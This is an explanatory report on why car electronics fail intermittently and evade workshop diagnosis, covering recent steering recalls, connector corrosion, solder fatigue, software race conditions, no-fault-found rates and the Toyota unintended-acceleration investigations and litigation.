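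This procedure is more thorough than Ford's, which selects the repair by fault code alone, because a Jeep with no stored code still gets a physical inspection. The inspection should find a loose plug or a badly inserted wire, but it is less likely to find a worn metal contact inside a plug that looks sound and holds firm. Whether that matters depends on what usually causes the high resistance. Most of the checks concern how the plug and wires were put together, which suggests that FCA US mainly suspected poor assembly. The dealer instructions do not give the number of claims or injuries, so they do not show how often the connection fails.

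### Two investigations that began without a cause

NHTSA opened investigation PE25009 into the 2017 and 2018 Chrysler Pacifica on 5 September 2025, after 94 owners complained. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the steering sticks during gradual turns, especially with the wheel near the 11 o'clock or 1 o'clock position, and the driver has to push harder to bring the wheel back to the centre. In many reported cases, the steering assist then suddenly returns, and the driver, still pushing hard, may turn the wheel too far. The agency estimated that 287,000 minivans could be affected, and it had no reports of crashes or injuries.

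NHTSA's title for the problem, "Intermittent Loss of Electric Power Steering", describes what owners felt and does not identify the cause. The position of the wheel helps narrow down the cause, but it fits at least two possibilities. The Pacifica's symptoms might come from wear in the torque sensor, as in the Ford Escape but slightly off centre. Friction in the gears could also make the wheel stick at one angle and then release, even with the electronics working normally.

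The complaints about the Ram ProMaster, a large van, give a stronger hint of an electrical cause. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists the 19 complaints behind investigation PE26002, which began on 2 March 2026. The Autopian's *The Feds Are Launching An Investigation* describes them as complaints of intermittent or complete loss of steering assist in vans from the 2022 and 2023 model years, an estimated 136,666 vehicles. Some owners blamed water in the steering ECU's connectors.

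The Autopian describes a video one owner had posted of a connector so corroded that its wires no longer made solid contact. In another video, the steering wheel briefly resisted the driver as power to the motor cut in and out. Water is a credible cause, since corroded contacts can fail intermittently. But 19 complaints amount to about one for every 7,200 vans, and one corroded plug doesn't show that the others failed for the same reason. How the water got in is also unexplained. A badly designed seal would affect every van, but a badly fitted one might affect only a few.

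### Heavy steering from mechanical faults

Steering can also become heavy or sticky when the electronics are working properly. Motor1's *Honda Recalls 1.7 Million Cars Over Increased 'Steering Difficulty'* reports that in October 2024 Honda began recalling 1,693,199 cars and SUVs because of excessive friction in the steering gearbox. The recall, 24V-744, includes versions of the Civic, CR-V, HR-V and Acura Integra. These cars have electric power steering, but the fault was in the gears the motor acts through.

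According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, Honda's supplier may have assembled the worm wheel, one of those gears, in a way that reduced its grease. A spring that presses on the gears may also have been too tight. Drivers might notice unusual noises or a "sticky" feeling when they turned the steering wheel. By late September 2024, Honda had received 10,328 warranty claims but no reports of injuries or deaths. The remedy was a new spring and more grease.

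The claims went back to 2021, and Reuters reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023 and upgraded it that November. Honda took about three years to get from the first claims to a recall, even though this fault was mechanical and much more common than the one in its 2026 software recall, so slow recognition isn't limited to software faults. The owners' descriptions also closely resemble the complaints about the Pacifica, which shows why a fault in an electronic steering system shouldn't be assumed to be electronic.

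Honda has also recalled over 880,000 SUVs and pickups sold or registered in certain states because a suspension part could rust until it failed, according to Consumer Reports' *Honda and Acura Recall SUVs and Trucks for Suspension Rust*. A rusting suspension part gets steadily worse and does not recover after it breaks, whereas a corroded electrical connector may be working normally again by the time a mechanic examines it.

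### A software cause or a software remedy?

News reports and carmakers often call a recall a "software recall" without making clear whether software caused the fault or is only the means of repair. The table shows the cause and the repair for each of the five steering recalls. The claim rate is the number of warranty claims divided by the number of recalled vehicles.

| Recall | Cause | Remedy | Claims per 1,000 vehicles | Reported injuries | From first report to recall |
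|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acura RDX, 25V-582 | Wrong software setting | New software from a dealer | 4.8 | None | 10 months |
| Honda and Acura, 26V-721 | Software error | New software from a dealer | 0.2 | 1 | Almost 5 years |
| Tesla, 25V-092 | Overstressed circuits | New software over the air | 8.0 | No known crashes | At least 18 months |
| Jeep, 26V-363 | Poor connection | Inspection, with a new pump and wiring if needed | Not given | Not given | Not given |
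| Honda gearbox, 24V-744 | Friction in the gears | New spring and grease | 6.1 | None | About 3 years |

The claim rates are only a rough guide, because the vehicles had been on the road for different lengths of time when the manufacturers counted the claims, and Tesla's figure includes claims that may have had another cause. Five recalls are also far too few to show whether software causes are rarer than hardware ones.

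The Tesla steering recall can be grouped with the two Honda software recalls because of its remedy, but its cause is closer to the Jeep's, since an electrical part could fail in both vehicles. Quartz reports that Tesla also recalled more than 218,000 cars in 2026 because a software defect delayed the rear-view camera image. Tesla fixed that defect over the air as well, so owners received much the same kind of repair for a programming mistake as for overstressed circuits.

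It can be unclear whether hardware or software caused a failure. Soni notes that only Teslas running older software were at risk of overvoltage. If newer software prevents the damage, the way the older software controlled the motor was arguably part of the cause. An engineer could equally say that the circuits should have tolerated the voltage. These explanations can both be true, and Tesla could choose whichever fix was cheaper. In the Ford Escape, the cause was more clearly hardware, a worn sensor, and the remedy was new software.

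In the RDX, correcting the number removes the defect completely, as long as the new software contains no new mistake. When software compensates for a weak part, the part is still in the car. It may last for years under gentler treatment, or it may keep wearing out, as the Escape's sensor could. An owner told that an update has fixed the car would need to know the cause of the fault to judge which of these outcomes is likely.

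A software remedy has a large practical advantage when the manufacturer can deliver it remotely. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) shows that 375,483 of Tesla's 376,241 cars, or 99.8 percent, already counted as repaired in the first figures Tesla filed, in July 2025. Some of them may have received the new software before the recall. Honda's gearbox repair needed a mechanic. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V744* (2026) shows that 1,491,474 vehicles, or 88 percent, had been repaired according to the figures filed in July 2026, 20 months after Honda began notifying owners. That left well over 150,000 unrepaired cars that might still be on the road. Honda's two software recalls have part of the same disadvantage, because owners still have to take the car to a dealer.

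## Why do electronic faults come and go, and why can workshops not find them?

Most intermittent faults need both a lasting weakness, such as a worn contact or a programming mistake, and a passing trigger, such as a bump, a cold morning or unlucky timing. The trigger is usually missing in the workshop, so a mechanic can test a faulty car all day without finding anything wrong.

### Worn connectors

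Electronics are often weakest where one conductor meets another. *The Integration of On-Line Monitoring and Reconfiguration Functions* (2007) lists interconnections among the most common failures in car ECUs. *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014), a review covering several industries, suggests that loose connections probably explain most published cases of electronics that failed in use and then passed their tests.

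The usual cause of these faults in a car is fretting corrosion. Auto Service World's *Fretting Over Intermittent Faults* explains how it develops in tin-plated contacts, the most common kind in vehicles. Soft tin has a thin skin of tin oxide, which does not conduct. Pushing a plug together cracks this skin, so that bare metal touches bare metal. Vibration and temperature changes then rub the two surfaces together by microscopic amounts. Each movement exposes fresh tin, which oxidises, and further movement scrapes the oxide into debris that slowly builds up between the contacts.

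From then on, the connection depends on how the surfaces touch. One bump can slide a bit of oxide between them and the next can push it aside. In a circuit that carries a large current, fretting tends to cause a permanent rise in resistance, but a sensor circuit carries a tiny current and can lose contact and regain it within moments. Gold contacts do not corrode in this way, but they cost too much for general use in cars.

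In 2014 General Motors recalled 2,440,524 Chevrolet, Pontiac and Saturn cars for a fault of this kind. Automotive Fleet attributes it to corrosion caused by micro-vibration in the wiring of the body control module, a computer that operates the brake lamps. According to General Motors, rising resistance made the voltage fluctuate in the circuit that senses the brake pedal, so the brake lamps could come on when the driver was not braking. *Recall Alert* (2014) reports that the lamps could also fail to light, and that the corrosion could disable cruise control, traction control, stability control and brake assist. A driver whose cruise control cut out now and then would be unlikely to suspect the brake lamp wiring. General Motors had received several hundred complaints and knew of 13 crashes and two injuries.

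### Cracked solder, moisture and tin whiskers

Solder joints crack because a circuit board and the ceramic parts on it expand by different amounts as they warm. The difference is typically about ten millionths of their length per degree Celsius. If a ceramic part 6 millimetres long and the board under it warm by 80 °C, the board grows about five thousandths of a millimetre more than the part, and the solder at each end stretches to make up the difference. Every trip repeats the strain, and after thousands of trips a crack can run right through a joint. The two faces of the crack may still touch and carry current until heat, cold or a bump moves them apart. A joint that opens only when hot will have closed again by the time the car has stood for an hour outside a workshop.

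Manufacturing defects can make solder joints fatigue sooner, according to *Data-Driven Requirement Development* (Wang, 2026), a master's thesis written at Volvo Cars. Gas or flux trapped in the solder leaves voids, which reduce the area that bears the load.

A damp film containing a little salt or leftover soldering flux lets current leak between neighbouring pins, which can be enough to shift the reading from a sensor with a weak signal. The leak stops when the ECU's warmth dries the board. While the film lasts, the voltage between the pins can also carry dissolved metal across the gap, building a fine thread that may burn through as soon as current flows in it. Corrosion remains after the water has gone, so each damp spell can leave the board or plug slightly worse.

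Tin whiskers are fine metal filaments that grow out of tin-plated surfaces, and even in dry conditions they can cause a short circuit by reaching the next pin. A whisker is so thin that the current may melt it. George and Pecht (2013), who examined an engine computer with tin-finished connector pins, warn that a whisker may also dislodge after causing a failure, which makes the failure hard to reproduce. Wang selected Volvo ECUs for their unusually low repair rates, yet the validation records for these ECUs include a whisker on one connector pin. Most whiskers probably do no harm, since a whisker has to grow long enough and in the right direction to touch something.

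### Voltage dips and flipped bits

Every battery, cable and plug has some resistance, so the voltage that reaches an ECU falls when the current rises. A steering motor can draw 50 amperes when the driver turns the wheel while parking. At that current, the poor connection in the Jeep example would lose 2.5 volts, but at 0.1 amperes it would lose only 0.005 volts. The ECU may therefore reduce or remove the steering assist during parking and have a normal supply a second later, when the driver lets go of the wheel. A mechanic who measures the voltage with the motor idle will read a normal 12 volts. A weak battery can cause a similar dip on a cold morning, when the starter motor draws a large current.

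Radiation can cause faults that leave even less evidence. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays constantly pass through cars, and very occasionally one strikes an atom in a memory chip. The collision releases electric charge that can turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. If the program writes to that location only at start-up, the error lasts until the driver restarts the car.

Many safety-critical ECUs store extra check bits that let them detect or correct a single flipped bit. A related problem in the larger computers that drive autonomous cars is that the processor itself can produce wrong results.

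### When two software tasks collide

Some software errors depend on timing. An ECU runs many tasks on one processor, and an urgent task can interrupt another halfway through its work. Suppose that one task counts pulses from a wheel sensor and stores the count in two bytes. Each byte holds a number from 0 to 255, and the high byte counts how many times the low byte has filled up. A count of 255 is therefore stored as 0 and 255, and a count of 256 as 1 and 0. An error can occur as the count passes from 255 to 256:

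1. The counting task writes the new high byte, 1.
2. Before it can write the new low byte, the steering task interrupts it and reads the count.
3. The steering task gets the new high byte and the old low byte, 1 and 255, which together mean 511.
4. The counting task resumes and writes the low byte, 0, so the stored count is now correct.

The steering task has read a count almost twice the true one, and a moment later the memory contains no trace of the error. Programmers call this a race condition, and it can be very rare. If both tasks run 100 times a second and the gap between the two writes lasts one microsecond, about one read in 10,000 falls into the gap. If the count rises by one on each run, the high byte changes only once in 256 counts, so the steering task gets a wrong number about once in 2.56 million reads, or once in seven hours of driving.

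The program is identical throughout those seven hours, and only the timing varies, depending on when messages arrive over the network, how much other work is waiting, and how fast each computer's clock runs at its present temperature. If engineers could reproduce these conditions exactly, the error would come back every time, but in practice they can't, so it looks random. Connecting a diagnostic tool can even make the error vanish, because the ECU spends time answering the tool, which changes the timing of its other tasks. Once somebody has found the gap, the repair is easy, because the program only has to block interruptions while it writes both bytes.

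Finding the gap before the product goes on sale is hard, even for companies that test every night on real hardware. *Intermittently Failing Tests in the Embedded Systems Domain* (2020) reports that one night is typically too short to run every test on every hardware version, and that staff start to distrust tests that fail only sometimes. The distrust is partly justified, because several of the nine possible reasons the study gives for such failures lie in the tests themselves, such as one test depending on another. The study also found that fixing a consistent failure often clears up more failed tests than fixing an intermittent one, which gives engineers a reason to leave the intermittent one for later.

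### Why a test drive finds nothing

Suppose a steering fault appears on 1 trip in 200. The chance that it does not appear on a single test drive is 0.995, and the chance that it does not appear on any of ten is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95 percent. A mechanic would need 139 drives for an even chance of experiencing the fault, and about 600 for a 95 percent chance.

Dealers do far less than that. One carmaker's guidance to dealers, in a 2026 NHTSA file, recommends at least 25 miles of mixed driving to reproduce a customer's complaint. Under the guidance, a dealer that finds no defect must not make any repair. Complaints that dealers cannot reproduce are common enough that another document published by NHTSA lists ready-made warranty codes for them, including one for power steering.

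The calculation assumes that the fault is equally likely on every trip, which is often wrong. If the fault appears only in damp weather and 1 trip in 20 is damp, it must appear on 1 damp trip in 10 to give the same overall rate. A mechanic who drove the car ten times on damp days would then have only a 35 percent chance of missing the fault, but would never find it on dry days. An owner who can describe the weather, the speed and the position of the steering wheel when the fault appeared may save the mechanic hundreds of drives.

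### Why the fault codes don't help

An ECU usually stores a fault code only after a reading has been wrong for a set time, because harmless electrical noise would otherwise fill its memory. If the ECU waits for 200 milliseconds of bad readings, a plug that loses contact for 50 milliseconds can cause a twitch in the steering without leaving a code. A shorter wait would record more brief glitches, which can lead to repair visits at which nobody finds a fault. Ungar points out in *Causes and Costs of No Fault Found Events* that such visits become more likely the more electronics a built-in test monitors.

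Some failures produce no fault code because they do not violate any rule the ECU checks. *Ben Johnson on why modern cars mysteriously fail*, a column for mechanics, describes cars that do not start because one ECU never receives a message it needs from another, such as confirmation of the gearbox's status. The diagnostic tool reports no faults in these cars.

Fault codes also disappear, as they did in the Ford Escape after 64 ignition cycles, and a mechanic may erase them before starting work. *Field failure analysis in the electronics supply chain* (Eckl, Sigmann and colleagues, 2015), a German industry guideline, tells suppliers to save the fault memory and software version of every returned part on arrival, but by then the part has already been through a workshop.

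Even when a fault code remains stored, it may identify a symptom rather than the cause. Johnson describes a car with a code for a short circuit in a 12-volt supply wire. The wire was sound, but the engine computer had a poor ground connection (the path by which current returns to the battery), and stray voltage was feeding back through another module onto the wire. The official troubleshooting procedure recommended a new power distribution box, which would not have fixed the fault. The engine computer had measured the voltage correctly, but its software attributed it to the wrong cause. Johnson found the fault by comparing live readings with those from an identical car.

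Replacing a part can also hide the real cause. Joe Barkai, an industry analyst quoted in Warranty Week's *Shadow Drivers of Warranty Cost* (2006), says the problem is very often a bent or corroded connector pin. To fit a new ECU, a mechanic has to unplug the connector and push it back in, which may restore the contact. The car then works, and the old ECU goes back to its manufacturer as defective. Auto Service World warns that if the cause is fretting, the fix may not last long.

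Regulators have the same difficulty as mechanics. After the dispute over sudden acceleration in Toyotas, a US expert committee wrote *The Safety Challenge and Promise of Automotive Electronics* for the Transportation Research Board. According to Claims Journal (2012), the report urged NHTSA to learn more about investigating faults that may leave no physical trace.

### How often testers find no fault

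Engineers record "no fault found" when they cannot reproduce a reported failure in the workshop or laboratory. The published rates are high, but they come from very different kinds of evidence.

| Product | Basis of the figure | Date | No fault found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control modules | Modules that owners had complained about, returned to one company | 1999 | More than 96% | Kimseng and colleagues |
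| Fuel injectors | 131 returned injectors | 2010 | 98% | Eckl and colleagues |
| Car parts in general | Carmakers' staff in a survey of 98 people | 2006 | Mostly 20–30% | Warranty Week |
| Car parts in general | Suppliers' staff in the same survey | 2006 | Above 50% for almost a third of them | Warranty Week |
| Aircraft electronics | Engineers' estimates in a literature review | 2014 | 30–50% | Khan and colleagues |

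Barkai, who ran the survey, thought the rate for electronic controllers might be as high as 70 or 80 percent, but this estimate did not come from the survey. None of these figures is recent, and none measures how many parts had intermittent faults. A part can pass its tests because the fault does not appear during testing, because the mechanic removed the wrong part, or because there was never a fault.

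The cruise control modules studied in *Physics-of-Failure Assessment of a Cruise Control Module* (Kimseng, Hoit and colleagues, 1999) probably had hidden faults, even though nearly all of them passed the manufacturer's bench tests. The complaints ranged from a system that would not engage to a car that accelerated past the set speed, and the problems came and went. Kimseng and colleagues concluded that the bench tests did not represent the conditions inside a car.

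Eckl and colleagues describe an equally well hidden fault in an oxygen sensor, which measures the exhaust gas. The sensor drew 7.5 complaints per 1,000 vehicles, mostly within the first 5,000 miles. Returned sensors passed the standard tests and the tests under load. Investigators then noticed scratches on the contact blades, looked specifically for brief interruptions in the connection, and found them. The complaints stopped after the manufacturer changed how it made the plug contacts.

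The fuel injectors in the table had an almost identical pass rate for the opposite reason. The drivers' complaints were real, but mechanics had been replacing the wrong part. Workshops had replaced the injectors, sometimes repeatedly in the same car, because engines were misfiring. Of the 131 tested intensively, three contained metal residue and 128 were in perfect order. Heavy soot on spark plugs from the same production period eventually led the carmaker to investigate how the engine regulated its air-fuel mixture.

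A complaint can also be mistaken. Eckl and colleagues describe a manufacturer of control units that rejected five amplifier chips because of random voltage spikes. The chip supplier could reproduce the spikes only after building the manufacturer's circuit. The spikes were normal for that chip, but the manufacturer's test was stricter than the chip's specification. A driver can similarly report a normal reduction in steering assist at high speed as a failure.

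Even without intermittent faults, a high share of returned units can test as fault-free because technicians guess which unit to replace. Khan and colleagues describe technicians under time pressure who replace three units to be sure of removing the faulty one. Two of the three returned units will then show no fault, a rate of 67 percent, even if every later test is perfect.

Thomas, Ayers and Pecht (2002) argue in *The "Trouble Not Identified" Phenomenon in Automotive Electronics* that a manufacturer should treat every returned part as a failure unless it can verify another reason for the return. This is sensible for parts that affect safety, because suspecting a good steering sensor costs only money, whereas clearing a faulty one could hurt somebody. But the same rule would have given a badly wrong count of faults in the injectors.

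### How engineers catch intermittent faults

One solution is to leave a recorder in the car until the fault returns. *Development of a Vehicle Data Recorder for Intermittent Fault Detection and Diagnostics* (Olrich and Wagner, 1997) describes one that monitored messages on the car's network and the voltages on selected wires. When a reading met a chosen condition, or the user triggered the recorder by hand, it saved the data from before and after that moment. It could store four events, and Olrich and Wagner reported that it reliably caught intermittent faults in the field.

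The earlier data matter most because they can show whether the supply voltage fell before or after the steering failed. But somebody has to choose in advance which signals to record, and a recorder that takes ten readings a second will miss a 20-millisecond dropout four times out of five. Network messages may show that an ECU rejected a torque reading without showing what happened at the pin.

Data from many cars can reveal faults that a single test drive would probably miss. Suppose 1 percent of a fleet of 10,000 cars have a bad part that fails on 1 trip in 200, and each car makes three trips a day. The fleet then has about 45 failures a month, enough for engineers to compare temperatures, software versions and driving modes. Honda took nine months to connect the Acura RDX's steering failures with the driving mode. A central record of the mode at each failure might well have shown the pattern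 sooner.

Carmakers do not always have such records. Wang wanted to compare the operating conditions of Volvo's ECUs with their reliability, but found no central dataset of those conditions and had to use repair records and production volumes instead. Repair records can include duplicates and replacements of working parts, so workshops' mistakes end up in the data. Fleet data also work best for faults that many cars share, because a single badly fitted plug will not stand out among 10,000 cars.

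Engineers can also try to reproduce the trigger in the laboratory by heating, cooling or shaking a suspect part while it runs. In another case described by Eckl and colleagues, 17 amplifier chips had passed the supplier's automatic tests, including one in the cold. The supplier then put them in the customer's circuit and lowered the temperature from 125 °C to −40 °C. Some of the chips gave too high a voltage when cold because of a random manufacturing defect.

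The measuring equipment also has to be fast enough. Knudsen (2019), in *The Right Stuff for Aging Electronics/Intermittence/No Fault Found*, argues that conventional test equipment for aircraft electronics will probably miss intermittent faults because of its known limitations. Knudsen was promoting a rival tester, but the criticism has a sound basis. A machine that checks 500 wires one after another tests each for only 0.2 percent of the time, so a brief break in one wire will usually happen while the machine is testing another.

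Even a stress test can miss a fault if it applies the wrong stress. Jacob (2018), in *Early Life Automotive Electronics Failures and Their Root Causes*, reports that car electronics frequently fail from combinations of influences that the usual qualification tests never reproduce. Handling a part can also repair it by accident. Eckl and colleagues describe an infrared diode whose internal layers had separated. The heat needed to unsolder it from its board could rejoin the layers, and the diode then passed every test. They advise sending the diode to its manufacturer still attached to the board. A faulty plug or ground connection is harder to preserve, because it may stay in the car when the mechanic sends the ECU away.

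## Did software cause Toyota's unintended acceleration?

Software probably did not cause most of the unintended acceleration that Toyota drivers reported around 2009 and 2010, but nobody has shown that it never did. NASA engineers studied the throttle software of the 2005 Camry and found no fault that could open the throttle by itself. In 2013 software experts told an Oklahoma jury that they had found one, and the jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash involving the same model. The alleged fault would have disappeared when the engine stopped, so there was no broken part that could settle the matter.

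### Floor mats, pedals or electronics?

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota switched from a mechanical to an electronic link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) counts 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration among the 426,911 complaints that NHTSA received from 2000 to 2010. Toyotas accounted for 3,054 of them, or 31 percent. The events were still very rare, with drivers typically reporting one a year for every 100,000 vehicles, or one in 1.4 billion miles.

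By the time NHTSA published its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), Toyota had recalled more than seven million vehicles for two mechanical defects: floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal, and pedals that could stick. NHTSA considered a trapped pedal the most likely cause of the few long, high-speed incidents, which were the most dangerous. But most complaints described a car that surged from a standstill or a very low speed, often while the driver was supposedly braking. In these cases, NHTSA thought the driver had most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake.

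The argument that drivers pressed the wrong pedal depends on NHTSA's tests, in which the brakes could overcome even a fully open throttle. If a driver reports braking hard while the car surged forward, either the throttle and brakes failed together or the driver was pressing the accelerator. A driver who makes this mistake may honestly report that the brakes did nothing. The mistake can also last a long time. In Santa Monica in 2003, a driver pressing the wrong pedal killed 10 people and injured 63 over 750 feet.

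Pumping the brakes with the throttle wide open, however, uses up the vacuum that helps the driver press the pedal. Without that vacuum, a Camry travelling at up to 30 mph could slow down adequately only if the driver pressed with 112 pounds of force. A report of weak brakes is therefore more credible when the car has been racing for some time than when it has just left a parking space.

Critics suspected the electronics because of the pattern of complaints. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a research firm critical of Toyota, pointed to significant increases in complaints about models with electronic throttles. NASA found no consistent change across models when Toyota introduced the system, but found an increase that coincided with publicity. Complaints alone therefore can't establish whether the electronics were at fault.

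### The tin whisker in the pedal

NASA's team had unrestricted access to the design and the source code, and it tested six cars whose owners had complained. It looked for anything that could open the throttle by more than 25 degrees without storing a fault code, because over half of the complaints seemed to involve an opening that large. The two hypothetical causes it identified were a pair of faults in the pedal sensors and a software malfunction that the backup checks missed.

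The Camry's pedal sends two signals, which the computer compares. In one faulty pedal, a tin whisker had partly connected the two signals, with a resistance of 248 ohms. A second whisker nearby had not touched anything. The team also found whiskers in similar places in pedals that had not failed. When the team reproduced the 248-ohm connection in a 2005 Camry, the car's response depended on what happened after the connection was made.

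| Situation | Fault code | Response to the pedal |
|---|---|---|
| The connection forms while driving | Stored, with a warning light | Limited throttle, which closes when the driver brakes |
| It forms while the car is off, and the driver starts the car with the pedal partly pressed | None | Jumpy, and full throttle is possible, if pressed slowly; limited throttle if pressed quickly |
| The driver restarts the car after a code has been stored | Remains stored | The same as in the row above |
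| Somebody clears the code or disconnects the battery | Does not return | The same as in the row above |

In every case, releasing the pedal closed the throttle and the brakes worked fully. The whisker alone could not make the car run away, but it was a latent fault. With it in place, a second fault could move both signals together in a way the computer would read as the driver pressing the pedal. That second fault needed a precise resistance in the right place at the right time. NASA would also have expected whiskers to trigger many fault codes in other cars, but Toyota's warranty records showed no such pattern.

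The researcher David Gilbert had already shown on television that two faults together could make a Toyota's engine race. Exponent (2010), an engineering firm working for Toyota, replied that he had done little more than connect three of the pedal's six wires to a circuit built for the purpose. That was a fair objection to using the demonstration as evidence about real crashes. But the whisker later showed that one of the two faults could occur naturally.

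### How NASA worded its conclusion on software

The software team spent four months examining more than 280,000 lines of code from the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. It used models of the throttle control, programs that search for common coding mistakes, and a tool called Spin that explores the different orders in which software tasks can run. With these tools, the team did not find software defects that "unilaterally cause" unintended acceleration. According to the report's summary, the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", but the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings.

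The public statements were firmer. In a U.S. Department of Transportation press release, a NASA engineer said there was "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction had caused large accelerations. Motor Authority's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, who dropped the qualification: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

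NHTSA's defect investigations look for a defect that would justify a recall. The National Academies' *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* notes that they are not designed to "prove out" a system, and that the agency does not regard doing so as its job. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to determine how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

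### A task that stops running

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car would not stop. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Neither of Toyota's two mechanical recalls covered the 2005 Camry (Koopman, 2014, *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*). Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, while her lawyers blamed the software.

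The plaintiffs' main software expert, Michael Barr, had examined Toyota's code. He explained that the engine computer ran 24 tasks and kept one bit in memory for each. If a task's bit changed from 1 to 0, the computer stopped running that task. One task, which he called Task X, calculated the throttle angle many times a second. If Task X stopped, another part of the program would hold the throttle at the last angle Task X had calculated. Restarting the engine would start the task again and leave nothing for a mechanic to find.

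This theory addressed a gap in NASA's reasoning. NASA had argued that a wrong value in memory would not last, because the software replaced most sensor and control data at least every 16 milliseconds. But if the task that replaces the value has stopped, the wrong value stays.

The experts also criticised the protections that should have caught such a failure:

- **Memory.** NASA had described circuits that correct a single flipped bit, and duplicate copies of the throttle variables. Barr testified that neither protected the task list or the stored throttle angle. This is a direct conflict about how the car was built, and only people with access to Toyota's design can resolve it. Error-correcting circuits would not stop a software bug from writing a wrong value in any case.
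- **The watchdog timer.** This timer restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting it. According to NASA, the lowest-priority task did the resetting. That detects an overloaded processor, but if Task X alone stops, the lowest-priority task can carry on resetting the timer.
- **Backup checks.** Dunn (2013), in *Toyota's killer firmware*, reports the criticism that one task handled all the fail-safes, so the fault that stopped the task would disable them too.

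A second processor had its own check, but it acted only when the driver pressed or released the brake. It would force the throttle to idle after about 0.2 seconds and stall the engine about three seconds later. Barr argued that this might not help a driver whose foot was already on the brake.

Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also testified for the plaintiffs. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), he argues that a safety-critical system is defective by design if a single failure can defeat it. This is a reasonable engineering standard, and it doesn't depend on what happened to Bookout's car.

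The jury found for the plaintiffs on 24 October 2013. It awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", according to *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death*. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* covered product liability, deceit and damages, so the jurors did not have to decide which bug, if any, had opened the throttle. Claims Journal reports that Toyota had won both earlier injury cases to reach a verdict since the recalls, and it won a third in California that same month.

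### Did the alleged fault fit the crash?

After the verdict, Barr claimed that his team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for. The Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) reproduces his statement, in which he adds that NASA never ruled software out. He was right about NASA, but his testimony gives weaker support for the larger claim. A software engineer who reviewed the published testimony in 2016 worked through where the driver's foot could have been when Task X stopped:

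- If it was on the accelerator, the throttle would stay open. But when the driver moved to the brake, the second processor would notice the mismatch and close the throttle.
- If it was on the brake, the driver had already released the accelerator. Task X would have closed the throttle before it stopped, and the throttle would stay closed.
- If it was on neither pedal, the throttle would also be closed, unless Task X stopped within a few milliseconds of the driver releasing the accelerator. Pressing the brake would then trigger the check.

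Bookout had braked to leave the highway, and Barr accepted that the acceleration began somewhere on the exit ramp, so the throttle was probably at idle shortly before. His explanation for the acceleration therefore required another fault. He suggested that corruption could affect several places in memory at once, and might change both the task list and the stored throttle angle. He also testified that the brake check was unreliable, but he could not recall why without his report, and the check had worked in every test he discussed.

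The reviewer concluded that the theory was not credible as an explanation of this crash. The reviewer accepted that Task X could stop and examined what would follow, which makes the argument stronger than a general defence of Toyota's code. However, the reviewer had not seen the source code or Barr's confidential report of more than 750 pages, and the reviewer's company later worked for several carmakers. The analysis also assumes that the second processor worked as designed.

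### How much can a search or a possible fault prove?

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault, and it lowers it more if the search was likely to find one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software had a 50 percent chance of containing a dangerous fault. If NASA's methods had a 60 percent chance of finding such a fault, finding nothing lowers the probability to 29 percent. If they had a 95 percent chance, it falls to 5 percent.

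Road tests could hardly have helped, because there was only one reported event for every 1.4 billion miles driven. A car travelling day and night at 30 mph would need about 5,300 years to cover that distance. Analysing the code avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of mistake that the tools can detect.

Showing that a software fault is possible doesn't show how often it happens compared with other causes. Suppose drivers pressing the wrong pedal cause 100 unexplained runaways for every one that software causes. The chance that software caused a particular runaway is then about 1 percent, though evidence from the crash can raise it. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) treats the skid marks at the Bookout crash as key evidence because they suggest that the driver was trying to stop. If such marks were 20 times as likely after a software fault as after a pedal mistake, the chance would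 rise to about 17 percent. The real ratios are unknown, but the example shows why a list of coding flaws can't establish the cause of a crash on its own.

### What the data recorders show

Many newer cars have an event data recorder, which saves information about the last seconds before a crash. When NHTSA inspected cars from alleged incidents in 2010, the recorders indicated that the drivers had pressed the accelerator and had either not braked or braked only in the last second or so. The one exception was a car with a trapped pedal.

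The recorder data are the best evidence for the wrong-pedal explanation because they do not depend on the driver's memory. But the recorder only stores what the car's electronics reported. If both accelerator pedal signals were wrong in the same way, it could show a pressed accelerator when the driver's foot was elsewhere. The absence of recorded braking would be harder to explain as an electronic fault, provided the brake signal reached the recorder without passing through the failed software.

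The 2005 Camry's recorder saved nothing from before a crash, so it could not help in the Oklahoma case. NASA also found that there was no way to capture what the software had been doing before an incident. A later investigator therefore could not determine whether Task X had stopped.

### What courts accept as proof

Judges have disagreed about what to do when such records are missing. Ida Starr St. John said her 2005 Camry surged forward in 2009 when she lifted her foot from the brake at a stop sign, and it ended up against a school building. In the federal ruling on her case, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, Judge Selna (2013) acknowledged that no single expert had tied an identified defect to the crash, but let the design-defect claim go to trial. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, circumstantial evidence could be enough where the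 product could not record its own failures. Selna excluded testimony about a supposed "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested it and had not.

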